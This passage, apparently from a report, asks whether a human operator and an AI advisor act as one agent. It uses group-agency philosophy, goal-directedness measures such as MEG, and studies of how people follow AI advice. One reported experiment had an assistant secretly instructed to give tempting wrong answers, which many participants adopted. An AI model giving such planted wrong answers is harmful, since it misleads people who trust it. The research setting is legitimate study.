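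Critics reply that the same reasoning would make the doctor's own beliefs redundant, because neurons already explain what she does. Rupert answers that psychology picks out patterns that we could describe only very awkwardly in terms of neurons, which is a good reason to add beliefs to our account of the world. But a second layer of beliefs would have to explain something that the first doesn't. His example comes from research on how animals look for food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals will go to the first site, as if the group had worked out how to share the food efficiently. But a single great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found there, so the pattern in a group of a hundred is just the sum of the individual birds' visits.

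The doctor and the model are a slightly harder case, because each alone would have decided against treating Omar, yet together they treat him. Explaining his treatment also requires mentioning their division of labour. But the doctor knows about that division, so Rupert can include it among her beliefs. A two-agent model that includes it predicts that Omar will get the drug and Felix won't. Although the pair's judgement differs from both individual ones, treating them as one agent doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

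List's argument for group agents doesn't support treating the pair as an agent either. He reasons that if we have to treat firms and states as agents to explain what they do, we have a provisional reason to think they are agents. But we don't have to treat the pair in the clinic as an agent to explain what it does. List also denies that cooperation is enough to create a group agent, citing striking workers and villagers who provide a public good together. Rupert accepts that some group may turn out to have mental states with explanatory value of their own, and regards this as a question for science.

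Treating the pair as one agent could still let an observer predict its behaviour from less information. Suppose that the doctor is good at judging eligibility, the model is good at reading tests, and Omar qualifies on both counts. An observer who regards the pair as one agent that wants to treat qualifying patients can predict from the facts about Omar that he will be treated, without knowing the doctor's or the model's conclusion, or which of them decides each question. If each gets its own question right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, this prediction will be right for about 90% of qualifying patients. An observer who knows both conclusions and the clinic's rules will do better, but has to find out a lot more.

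The composite model can be this simple only because the clinic gave each question to whichever of the two, doctor or AI, is better at it. If the clinic swaps the roles, the decision depends on the doctor's reading of Omar's test and the AI's judgement of his eligibility. Both are negative, so he goes home without the drug. A composite model that includes only the goal and the facts about Omar still predicts that he will be treated. The two-agent model predicts the correct outcome with one line changed.

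### What the pair knows

An observer who treats the pair as one agent also has to decide what the pair knows. In *Hybrid collective intentionality*, Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) consider this question for groups that contain machines. They start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of interpretation, in which an ideal interpreter knows all the physical facts about a person and looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain the person's choices, given the person's evidence. To extend this method to a group, they need to say what counts as the group's evidence.

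A group's evidence can't include everything its members believe. Brouwer and colleagues imagine an employee who buys aeroplanes for an airline and has strong views on breakfast cereal, which nobody would want to include in the airline's evidence. A group's evidence can also include information that no member believes. If Uber installed sensors that ping when it rains, so that it could raise its prices, they would count the sensors' information as Uber's evidence, even though a sensor probably has no beliefs. If nobody noticed a ping, they would say that Uber had the evidence and failed to act on it.

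By this reasoning, the pair knows that Omar's test is positive as soon as the model has read it, even if the doctor never opens the result. This may be reasonable to say when judging who was negligent, but it's a risky basis for forecasts, because an observer who expects the pair to act on what it knows will predict a treatment that never happens. Counting only what reaches the doctor would be safer but, as in the shop, treating the pair as one agent would then give the same forecast as treating the doctor as an informed human.

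Brouwer and colleagues consider the alternative of treating machines as extensions of their users, like Otto's notebook. They reject this as a general account because it requires every machine's contribution to go through some human. In their airport security example, a camera can recognise a danger and raise the alarm itself. It seems arbitrary to treat the camera as part of a nearby guard's mind when we wouldn't treat a human lookout that way. But in our pair the advisor takes no action, so everything it contributes goes through the operator, and the objection to this simpler account is much weaker than it is for an airport.

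### What happens when something goes wrong

Even after a run of successful forecasts, observers can learn more about whether a system has a goal by interfering with it. Strohmaier adapts an example from *Group Agency* in which a robot moves towards cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up. It seems to want the cylinders upright, so the observer tests this by knocking one over, and the robot stands it up again. He gives a similar test for a group. If a philosophy department's library team wants its books in order, someone who takes a book off the shelf and leaves it on a table should later find it back in its place.

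A *perturbation test* for the pair would follow the same plan:

1. Before starting, write down the supposed goal and what would count as reaching it.
2. Introduce a mistake that leads away from the goal unless someone corrects it.
3. Make sure that some sign of the mistake can reach the operator or the advisor.
4. See whether the pair still reaches the goal, and who corrected what.

In a simulated version of the clinic, the observer could introduce an error by either the doctor or the model. Suppose the model reports "positive", but the doctor misreads it as "negative" and records that Omar doesn't need the drug. If the model checks the record and queries the entry, Omar still gets the drug. Or suppose the model reports a positive test as negative. The doctor notices that Omar has the typical symptoms, asks for a repeat test, and treats him when the new result comes back. If neither correction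 happens, the earlier successes showed only that the two of them do well when nothing goes wrong.

The third step matters because even a determined agent can't correct a mistake it can't notice. The robot may want all the cylinders upright and still leave one lying behind a wall. If the doctor and the model have no evidence of the error, we can learn only about their information, not their goals, from the fact that Omar went untreated.

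A pair can also pass the test without having a goal of its own. If the doctor catches every mistake, her own wish to treat qualifying patients explains the results, and the composite adds nothing. The case for the composite is strongest if the doctor makes some corrections and the model makes others, in a pattern that is hard to predict. An observer who treats the pair as one agent can then predict that qualifying patients will eventually get the drug, and usually be right, while one who treats them as two agents has to work out who will catch which mistake. Rupert could still say that the doctor and the model each have the goal separately. He may be right, but forecasting would be easier with the composite.

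The shop from the earlier sections would probably do worse. Suppose the model confuses two products and recommends one that nobody buys. If the pair wants sales, poor sales should soon lead it to change the display. But if the manager just follows recommendations and the model gets no new sales figures until next month, the unpopular product stays in the window. An observer who had seen only good recommendations could easily have concluded that the pair wanted sales, and would keep wrongly predicting a new display until the figures arrive.

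### A room, a stored conversation and a puppet

Philosophers have raised two famous objections to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for a mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook written in English. When people pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols, and hands back answers that read like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding.

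According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including its rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that one head would now contain two sets of beliefs, one of which the man can't report in English. Whoever is right, an observer who wants to predict the answers should ask what a Chinese speaker would say, because the man's own beliefs about the symbols are almost useless for this. So the room is a clear case in which a composite model predicts much better than a human-only model.

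Searle's Chinese room is a less helpful guide to the clinic. The rulebook does nothing until the man applies it, so there is no obvious second agent to credit with understanding Chinese. The AI model produces its answers by itself, so an observer can attribute the reading of the test to the model without changing the beliefs they attribute to the doctor or assuming a larger system that knows both. The doctor can also reject the model's answer, unlike the man in the room, who follows every rule.

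Searle's account of teamwork places all intentions in individual minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a single person can have an intention of the form "we intend", even if that person is hallucinating the partners. The doctor could then intend that "we" treat the patients who qualify, whether or not the model intends anything. This goal would concern the pair but belong only to the doctor, so an observer could include it in an ordinary model of the doctor.

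Ned Block's 1981 objection is based on an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and talks by looking up these replies. It talks as well as a person, but Block thought that any intelligence on display belonged to its programmers. One common response is that there are too many possible conversations for anyone ever to build such a machine, so anything that really talks this well must work in some other way. Behaviour can then still be evidence of a mind, but this partly concedes Block's point because it relies on what must be going on inside. List can accept that, but someone who thinks that successful interpretation is all there is to having a mind can't.

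Along with Block's machine, Strohmaier mentions an example by Christopher Peacocke that is closer to our pair. In it, a computer on Mars controls the nerves of a brainless human body by radio, so that the body behaves like an ordinary person. The intentional stance works as well on this body as on anyone, yet the body doesn't seem to believe anything. The philosopher Bruno Mölder replies that our everyday practice of ascribing beliefs never covered bodies without brains. One could also borrow the systems reply and say that the body and the computer together have the beliefs.

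An operator who always follows the advisor's recommendations looks much like the puppet from outside, but the two behave differently when the connection fails. The puppet falls over without its radio signal. If the clinic's model goes offline and the doctor has to settle both questions herself, she keeps seeing patients, but Omar doesn't get the drug.

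## Measuring how much a goal ascription predicts

To rank rival models of the pair, an observer needs each model to give a probability for every choice the operator might make, such as "95% cheap lamp, 5% solid lamp". A forecast like "She will probably display the cheap lamp" is too vague to score. The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in *nats*. The best possible score is 0, for a forecast that gave 100% to what happened. The 95% forecast scores −0.05 if the operator displays the cheap lamp and −3.00 if she displays the solid one. A forecast that gives each of two products a 50% chance scores −0.693 every morning, whichever one she displays.

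Forecasters do best on this score by stating the probabilities they believe. If the cheap lamp goes up on 95% of mornings like this one, a forecast of 95% averages −0.199. A forecast of 99% averages −0.240 because the score heavily penalizes its rare misses, and a forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad score the first time it is wrong. The score also fits Dennett's test for real patterns, because every 0.693 nats gained over a coin toss shortens the record by one bit.

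### From a goal to a score

A goal alone doesn't give probabilities for what a system will do. If a mouse wants cheese, we expect it to head for the cheese, but how reliably it does so depends on its competence. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) deal with this by considering every level of competence. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the system is assumed to want it.

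In their example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a utility function. The decision here is which way the mouse moves, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the least committed policy that achieves it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the least committed one is as random as it can be while still reaching that average.
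3. Score each of these policies as a forecast of what the mouse really does, and keep the best one.
4. Subtract the score of a forecaster who gives every action the same probability.

Using the most random policy keeps out assumptions that the goal doesn't justify, such as a preference for turning left. For a single decision, this policy gives action *d* in situation *s* a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *d* in *s*), a rule similar to the one in Kenneth Regan's model of chess players. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The score is then

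MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where π_β(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the mouse took, *n* is the number of available actions, and the average runs over the mouse's actual behaviour. With several decisions, one adds up their terms.

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy also gives that direction a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. With five options the maximum would be 1.61, so scores are comparable only for the same set of decisions.

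Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because β can halve to compensate. This matters because utilities have no natural scale. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this could make the score for such behaviour negative.

### The shop in numbers

The paper doesn't discuss advisors. This report applies it to the shop, using invented numbers. Suppose that the manager's own goal and the advisor's objective favour the same product on half the mornings and different products on the other half. The better product is always better by the same amount. The advisor always recommends what its objective favours. The *follow rate* is the share of decisions in which the manager chooses a product because the advisor recommends it. Otherwise, she chooses what her own goal favours.

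At a follow rate of 0.9, she displays the shared favourite whenever there is one, and the objective's favourite on 90% of the other mornings. Her choices therefore match the objective 95% of the time and her own goal 55% of the time.

| Follow rate | Advisor's objective | Her own goal | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.531 |
| 0.7 | 0.270 | 0.046 | 0.388 |
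| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.347 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.531 |

The second and third columns give the scores, in nats, of the composite that takes over the advisor's objective and of the human-only model. At a follow rate of 0.9, the composite predicts much better. Suppose that over twenty mornings, 19 displays match the objective and 11 match her own goal. The composite then makes its matches about 20,000 times as probable as coin tossing would, while the human-only model makes its matches only 1.1 times as probable.

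The two-agent model uses both goals and scores better still, at 0.531. Her own goal predicts almost nothing by itself, but it helps identify the mornings when the choice is certain, because the product that both goals favour always goes in the window. The informed-human model gets the same score once the recommendation is on the screen. The two-agent model's lead over the composite is only 0.036 nats a morning, so it would typically take about 83 mornings for the record to favour it by 20 to 1. At a follow rate of 0.5, where the two single goals tie, 14 mornings would be enough.

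A composite could also have a blended goal. Suppose the pair earns 1 point for displaying the more satisfying product and 1.5 points for displaying the better seller. With β at about 4.4, this goal predicts that the pair will display the better seller 90% of the time when the two products differ, and almost always display the shared favourite when one product is both. It also scores 0.531, so on these data the observer can't tell a pair with a blended goal from a manager who usually takes advice.

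Unequal stakes would distinguish the two explanations. If one product sold slightly better but broke far more often, the blended goal would predict that the pair rejected it, whereas a manager who follows 90% of recommendations regardless of the stakes would still usually display it. Switching off the advisor would also distinguish them, because the manager would then pursue her own goal every morning.

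### Goals that the pair can't affect

Suppose the manager displays umbrellas whenever rain is forecast. If we ascribe to the pair a desire for rain, MEG is exactly zero, even though the displays fit the weather very well. Every policy leads to the same amount of rain, so the least committed policy is to choose at random, which predicts her displays no better than chance. A desire to sell umbrellas can score well, because what she displays affects what she sells.

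If the manager never opens the model's answers, they also score zero for any goal about her displays or sales. This zero means only that the answers do nothing to bring the goal about. They may still be easy to predict from the model's training.

### From the answer to the act

The advisor's answer affects sales only by affecting what the manager displays. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an intermediate variable blocks every path between a decision and an outcome, the decision's MEG score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. The advisor's score for what the manager displays must therefore be at least as high as its score for sales. The paper calls such intermediate aims *pseudo-terminal goals*, because they look like goals that the system has for their own sake.

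To prove this, they rate each act by the average utility of the outcomes it leads to. Every policy then has the same average utility whether acts or outcomes are rated, so any forecast derived from a goal about outcomes can also be derived from some goal about acts.

The act can have the higher score. Suppose the shop has three products. A and B always sell equally well, and C never sells. The model always recommends A, and the manager always displays it. A sales goal doesn't distinguish A from B, so its best prediction is 50% for each, which scores 0.41. A goal of getting A into the window predicts the recommendation perfectly and scores 1.10.

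However, the theorem requires the act to block every path, including paths through a common cause. Suppose the kettle sells best on half the mornings and the toaster on the other half, and the model always names the better seller. Customers' tastes now affect both sales and, through the model's records, the recommendation. The model scores 0.69 for sales but zero for getting either product into the window, because it recommends each half the time. For the theorem to apply, the observer has to include which product sells best that morning, so that the intermediate goal becomes "she displays the better seller".

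When the condition holds, evidence that the advisor is aiming at sales should already appear in its effect on the displays, so the observer doesn't have to wait for the sales figures. But the theorem is about the advisor's answers, and it doesn't establish that the advisor's aim is also a goal of the pair.

### Choosing the variables and the mornings

Any measure of this kind has to exclude trivial goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that in their framework every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, even if only in a trivial way. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG has a similar problem if the target includes the system's own actions, because any system that follows a fixed rule then gets the maximum score. They avoid this by scoring goals about things the actions affect. An observer of the shop should likewise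 use sales or customer satisfaction as the target rather than the displays.

A poor choice of variables can also hide a goal. If the developer trained the model to raise profit margins but the observer measured only sales, the score could be low even though the model pursued its goal consistently. A low score therefore means only that the measured variables contain little evidence of a goal.

Computing MEG also requires knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The shop's records show how well the kettle sold on the mornings when it was in the window, but not how well the toaster would have sold in its place. MacDermott and colleagues say that one can't compute MEG from observational data alone, because one has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. They also warn that MEG may take too much computation for large problems.

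The most important limitation for forecasting is that a score holds only for the mix of situations in which the observer measured it. Suppose the follow rate stays at 0.9, but the two goals now agree on 90% of mornings instead of half. The score for the manager's own goal rises from 0.005 to 0.391, although she hasn't changed. The observer could distinguish the goals by looking only at the mornings when they conflict, but would have to check the sign of β. Both goals score 0.368 on those mornings, because she regularly does the opposite of what her own goal favours.

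Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. An observer knows this and knows what the AI is trying to maximise. The AI then receives patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two accounts of how the disease works fit all the data so far, but the first treatment is better under one account and the second is better under the other. The observer doesn't know which account the AI relies on, so can't rule out either choice. In general, ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were common in the earlier data.

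### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse story, and MEG already gives reasonable results for these.

In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition counts any agent as directed at anything outside its influence. But MEG is zero here, for the same reason as with the rain. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This would be a good objection to a measure that divided by the highest possible score. MEG doesn't do that, and a score of zero means that the goal doesn't help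 a forecaster predict the behaviour.

In another example, a stone replaces the mouse, and the authors accept that the zero-score result may apply to it. A stone has only one option, so there is nothing to predict. In a third, the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The authors think the verdict depends on how one models the case. But if the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy does equally well and the score is again zero.

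Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, the pair in the shop might want sales today, sales this year or profit. MEG can distinguish these goals only if they lead to different choices in the data, and it does not favour simple goals by default.

MacDermott and colleagues scored an agent that played optimally in a simulated world of forty squares. The score was 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal but fell to 16.8 when three did, because an easier goal provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed above 32, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. An observer who searches freely will tend to find overly specific goals in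 the same way.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, the simple causal diagram no longer works, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This problem doesn't arise during a single morning in the shop, because the model answers first and the manager acts second. Over several months they could influence each other, for example if the developer retrained the model on her reactions while she adjusted her trust in it.

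Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's way of modelling it, not a property of the system alone. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat 0.495 as proof that the pair really wants sales. It is a much weaker objection to a forecasting contest, because once the observers have agreed on the variables and the mornings, their preferences no longer affect which model scores higher. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

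### Newer measures

MEG doesn't separate motivation from ability, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell gets a low score even if it tries its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

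In one study, researchers asked eight language models to build towers from blocks, and tested the necessary skills separately to estimate how well each model could have done. Most of these models, which date from early 2025 or before, didn't fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements of the blocks.

In the shop, if the manager could fulfil either goal perfectly, this measure would equal the follow rate for the advisor's goal (sales) and one minus the follow rate for her own (satisfaction). At a follow rate of 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.1. But suppose that without advice she could pick the better seller only 80% of the time. An observer who took 80% as the limit of her ability would get (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.5 for sales. Everitt and colleagues treat a result above 1 as a sign that someone has misjudged the system's abilities, and here the observer has left out the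 advisor. A measure of how hard she pursues sales must therefore be based on what she and the advisor can do together, even if only one of them has that goal.

A system may also fail because its beliefs are wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid. They trained decoders to read the model's internal activity and recover the approximate positions it represented for itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with this internal map, so some that looked like mistakes on the real grid made sense on the map. An observer of the shop could examine the AI advisor in this way, but not the manager.

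Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measure beliefs from behaviour alone. They asked models sixteen differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They then estimated a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number explained about 60–90% of the variation in the remaining answers, and adding a second number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The same comparison would work for an operator and an advisor. If adding a second number for the operator's separate belief clearly improved predictions of what she did, the pair wouldn't have a single set of beliefs in any sense useful to a forecaster.

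None of these measures was designed for groups. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent when a single-agent model correctly predicts its behaviour, including after someone changes the circumstances. The paper's first example resembles an advisor and an operator. In some AI systems, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to get a high prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself. The paper proves that, for a single decision, one agent that maximises reward is an exact simplification of the two. This result relies on the critic correcting its predictions whenever the rewards change.

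If neither member adapts, the result can be the opposite. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members keep the same policies however their environment changes is an agent only in a trivial sense. A model that is never retrained and a manager with a fixed habit of following it could be such a group and still score 0.495 for sales.

Their other example is a simulation of five countries, in which 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, and by 95.0% under a system that used payments to encourage honest voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error rose by 9.3%. The pollution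 levels came from a model of the individual citizens, so treating countries as agents could save effort but couldn't be more accurate than that model. Of the three systems, the random choice of citizen most resembles a manager who follows half of her advisor's recommendations for no predictable reason. In the shop example, the sales goal's score falls to 0.131 with such a manager.

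## How the operator uses advice, and what the observer can see

The two-agent and informed-human models tied in the shop's scores because the advisor always recommended what its objective favoured. Real advisors are less predictable, so an observer may know what a developer trained a model to do and still be unsure what it will recommend in a given case. The operator may also not act on the recommendation, even when it is clear. How much it helps to know the objective therefore depends on how well the objective predicts the advice, how the operator responds to that advice, and whether the observer can already see it.

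### What the objective adds

Here G is the advisor's objective, A is its advice, Y is the operator's act, and X is everything else in the observer's file. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; G | X) is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score improves on average when they already know X and then learn G, provided they always state the right probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero if G adds no information about Y beyond what X provides.

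Suppose that the objective affects the act only through the advice, and that the file contains anything else that influences both the act and either the advice or the objective. Once the observer knows A and X, learning G then leaves the forecast unchanged:

I(Y; G | A, X) = 0.

Statisticians say that the advice *screens off* the objective.

An observer who hasn't seen the advice can gain from knowing the objective, but only up to a limit. To find it, add up what the advice and the act together reveal about the objective, starting with the advice on the left and with the act on the right:

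I(G; A | X) + I(G; Y | A, X) = I(G; Y | X) + I(G; A | Y, X).

The second term is zero because of the screening off, and the last can't be negative. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so

I(Y; G | X) ≤ I(A; G | X).

Knowing the objective can't improve a forecast of the act by more than it would improve a forecast of the advice. It also can't improve the forecast of the act by more than seeing the advice would.

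In an invented example, the observer thinks it equally likely that the developer trained the shop's model to raise sales or satisfaction. On mornings like Tuesday, when the cheap lamp would sell better but the solid one would please customers more, a sales-trained model recommends the cheap lamp 80% of the time and a satisfaction-trained model 20% of the time. The manager follows 90% of recommendations and otherwise displays the solid lamp.

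| What the observer knows | Average score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.688 |
| The objective | −0.532 |
| The advice | −0.163 |
| Both | −0.163 |

Knowing the objective improves the score by 0.156 nats. This improvement cannot exceed 0.193 nats, which is how much knowing the objective improves a forecast of the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation improves the score by 0.526 nats, and knowing the objective as well adds nothing further. If the manager followed only half of the recommendations, the limit would be the same, but knowing the objective would improve the score by just 0.063 nats.

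So if the advice is in the file, a composite that takes over the advisor's objective can't beat the best possible informed-human forecast, though it could still beat a poor one. The result doesn't account for how well the observer uses the information, and an observer with twenty mornings on record may badly misjudge how the manager responds to advice.

### When the objective still helps

The result fails if the operator knows the objective and discounts the advice because of it. Suppose the manager learns what the developer trained the model for, and follows 90% of recommendations from a satisfaction-trained model but only 30% from a sales-trained one. On mornings when the model recommends the cheap lamp, an observer who has read the recommendation gains another 0.127 nats from knowing the objective. Adding the manager's beliefs about the model to the file restores the screening off. Even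 false beliefs matter, because a manager who wrongly thinks the developer has retrained the model to raise sales will discount good advice.

A less obvious exception arises when the observer can't see the manager's own evidence. Suppose the model recommends the cheap fan, and the observer doesn't know whether customers have been returning it. If the model aims at satisfaction, the recommendation suggests that buyers are happy, so the manager probably has no reason to refuse. If the model aims at sales, customers may well have been returning the fan, which would give her a reason to refuse. The objective therefore helps to predict what she will do, even though it affects her only through the advice. The limit on the objective's value can also fail here. Both results hold again once the observer's file includes her returns counter.

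People also choose their advisors. A manager who cares mostly about sales may buy a model trained for sales, so the model's objective is evidence about her goal. An observer who already knows her goal learns nothing more about it from the model's objective, but one who doesn't could easily mistake her preference for the model's influence.

Finally, the observer's record of the advice has to include everything the operator receives. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) predicts a person's decision with a small neural network whose inputs are the case details, the AI's prediction and its explanation. The network also receives the case details combined with the explanation, because an explanation can redirect a person's attention to the details it highlights. An observer who records only "cheap lamp" as the advice would miss a persuasive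 paragraph about the lamp's colour, and the objective might help to predict that paragraph.

### From the answer to the decision

Researchers have modelled several stages in the use of advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) describes a model by Kumar and colleagues of when people rely on themselves and when they ask an AI. In another, Wang, Lu and Yin use a theory of choice under risk to model how people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of adopting a recommendation.

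Li and colleagues' own model starts with how someone would decide alone. In their experiment, people predicted whether patients had diabetes. The model gives each detail of a case, *x*, a weight, *w*, that reflects how much it matters to the person. It adds up the weighted details and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the person predicts diabetes if this number is above 0.5. Advice changes the weights:

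result with advice = sigmoid[(*w* ± *c*δ) · *x*].

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, and δ measures how strongly the person responds. The sign is plus if the AI predicts diabetes and minus if it doesn't. δ is positive for people who trust the AI and negative for people who distrust it, so the AI's advice moves the second group away from its prediction.

Suppose a person's own total is −0.4, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.40, so alone she would predict no diabetes. The AI predicts diabetes, and at full confidence its advice would add 0.6 to her total. At 90% confidence it adds 0.54, which brings the result to 0.53, and she changes her mind. At 60% confidence it adds 0.36, which brings the result to 0.49, and she doesn't. If her own total had been −2, even advice given at full confidence wouldn't have changed her mind. The same person can therefore follow the same AI's advice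 in one case and reject it in another, depending on how strong her own view is.

Li and colleagues tested the model with three kinds of help. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence immediately, some had to give their own answer first, and some saw only an explanation that highlighted important details. For all three kinds of help, the model predicted final decisions more accurately than the other models they fitted to the same data, and it still predicted well with limited training data. But it treats each decision separately, so it doesn't cover a manager who gradually loses trust after a run of bad recommendations.

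In all these calculations, the AI's inner workings matter only through what it shows the person, so the model is an informed-human model. Forecasting is easier when people give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, because the forecaster doesn't have to infer their unaided view.

### How often people follow an AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small additional online sample. Participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

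In the first experiment, people with access to the chat opened it on just over half of the questions. The table shows the share who then adopted the AI's answer.

| Experiment | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

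These figures aren't follow rates as defined for the shop, because some people would have given the same answer without the AI. Comparing accuracy gives a better estimate. In the first experiment, people without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they never opened the chat. Whether the AI was correct was set at random, so the difference of 39.5 percentage points must come from the advice. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the AI advised, the advice determined whether people were right on about 40% of all questions, or about 74% of those on which they asked.

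An observer therefore gains a lot from knowing whether someone has asked the AI. I calculate from the published rates that knowing what the AI would answer improves a forecast of whether a participant gets the question right. The improvement is about 0.08 nats overall and roughly 0.3 nats among people who opened the chat.

People also differ in how often they consult the AI. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and the quality of the AI's answers made no reliable difference to their accuracy. When the other 315 had no time limit, they were correct 80.0% of the time if the AI was right and 20.4% if it was wrong. A human-only model would predict the first group's behaviour well and the second's badly, and a follow rate averaged over all participants would not describe either group.

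Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. So an observer who measured the follow rate before a shop introduced a bonus for low returns could easily overestimate the rate afterwards.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers *cognitive surrender*, and count every adopted wrong answer as a case of it. That seems too broad, since someone could think hard about a wrong answer and still find it convincing. A forecaster can use the adoption rates without knowing whether people thought critically. Shaw, quoted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, also warns that showing people a ready-made AI answer isn't the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask.

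Evidence on personal advice is less direct. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. We can't tell from such reports whether the advice changed people's decisions or agreed with what they would have decided anyway. The same paper cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, which is another reason to put the whole answer, including the justification, in the file.

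### An AI that gives no advice

An AI can change what people do without recommending anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's problem. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would leave Box A. Their choice could not change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more.

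In the second of four studies, 42–45% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15.3% when they thought the contents were random. No AI was actually predicting anything, so an AI's objective or recommendation can't explain the difference. An observer who had studied only people choosing without an AI would have predicted these choices badly.

Adding the operator's beliefs about the AI to the file may not fully solve this. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, which is harder for an observer to find out.

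### Pilots and collision warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots don't ask for these *resolution advisories*, so this case leaves out the first stage of taking advice. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey them immediately, even if air traffic control has given them a different instruction. An observer on the ground can see the advice because the aircraft transmits it.

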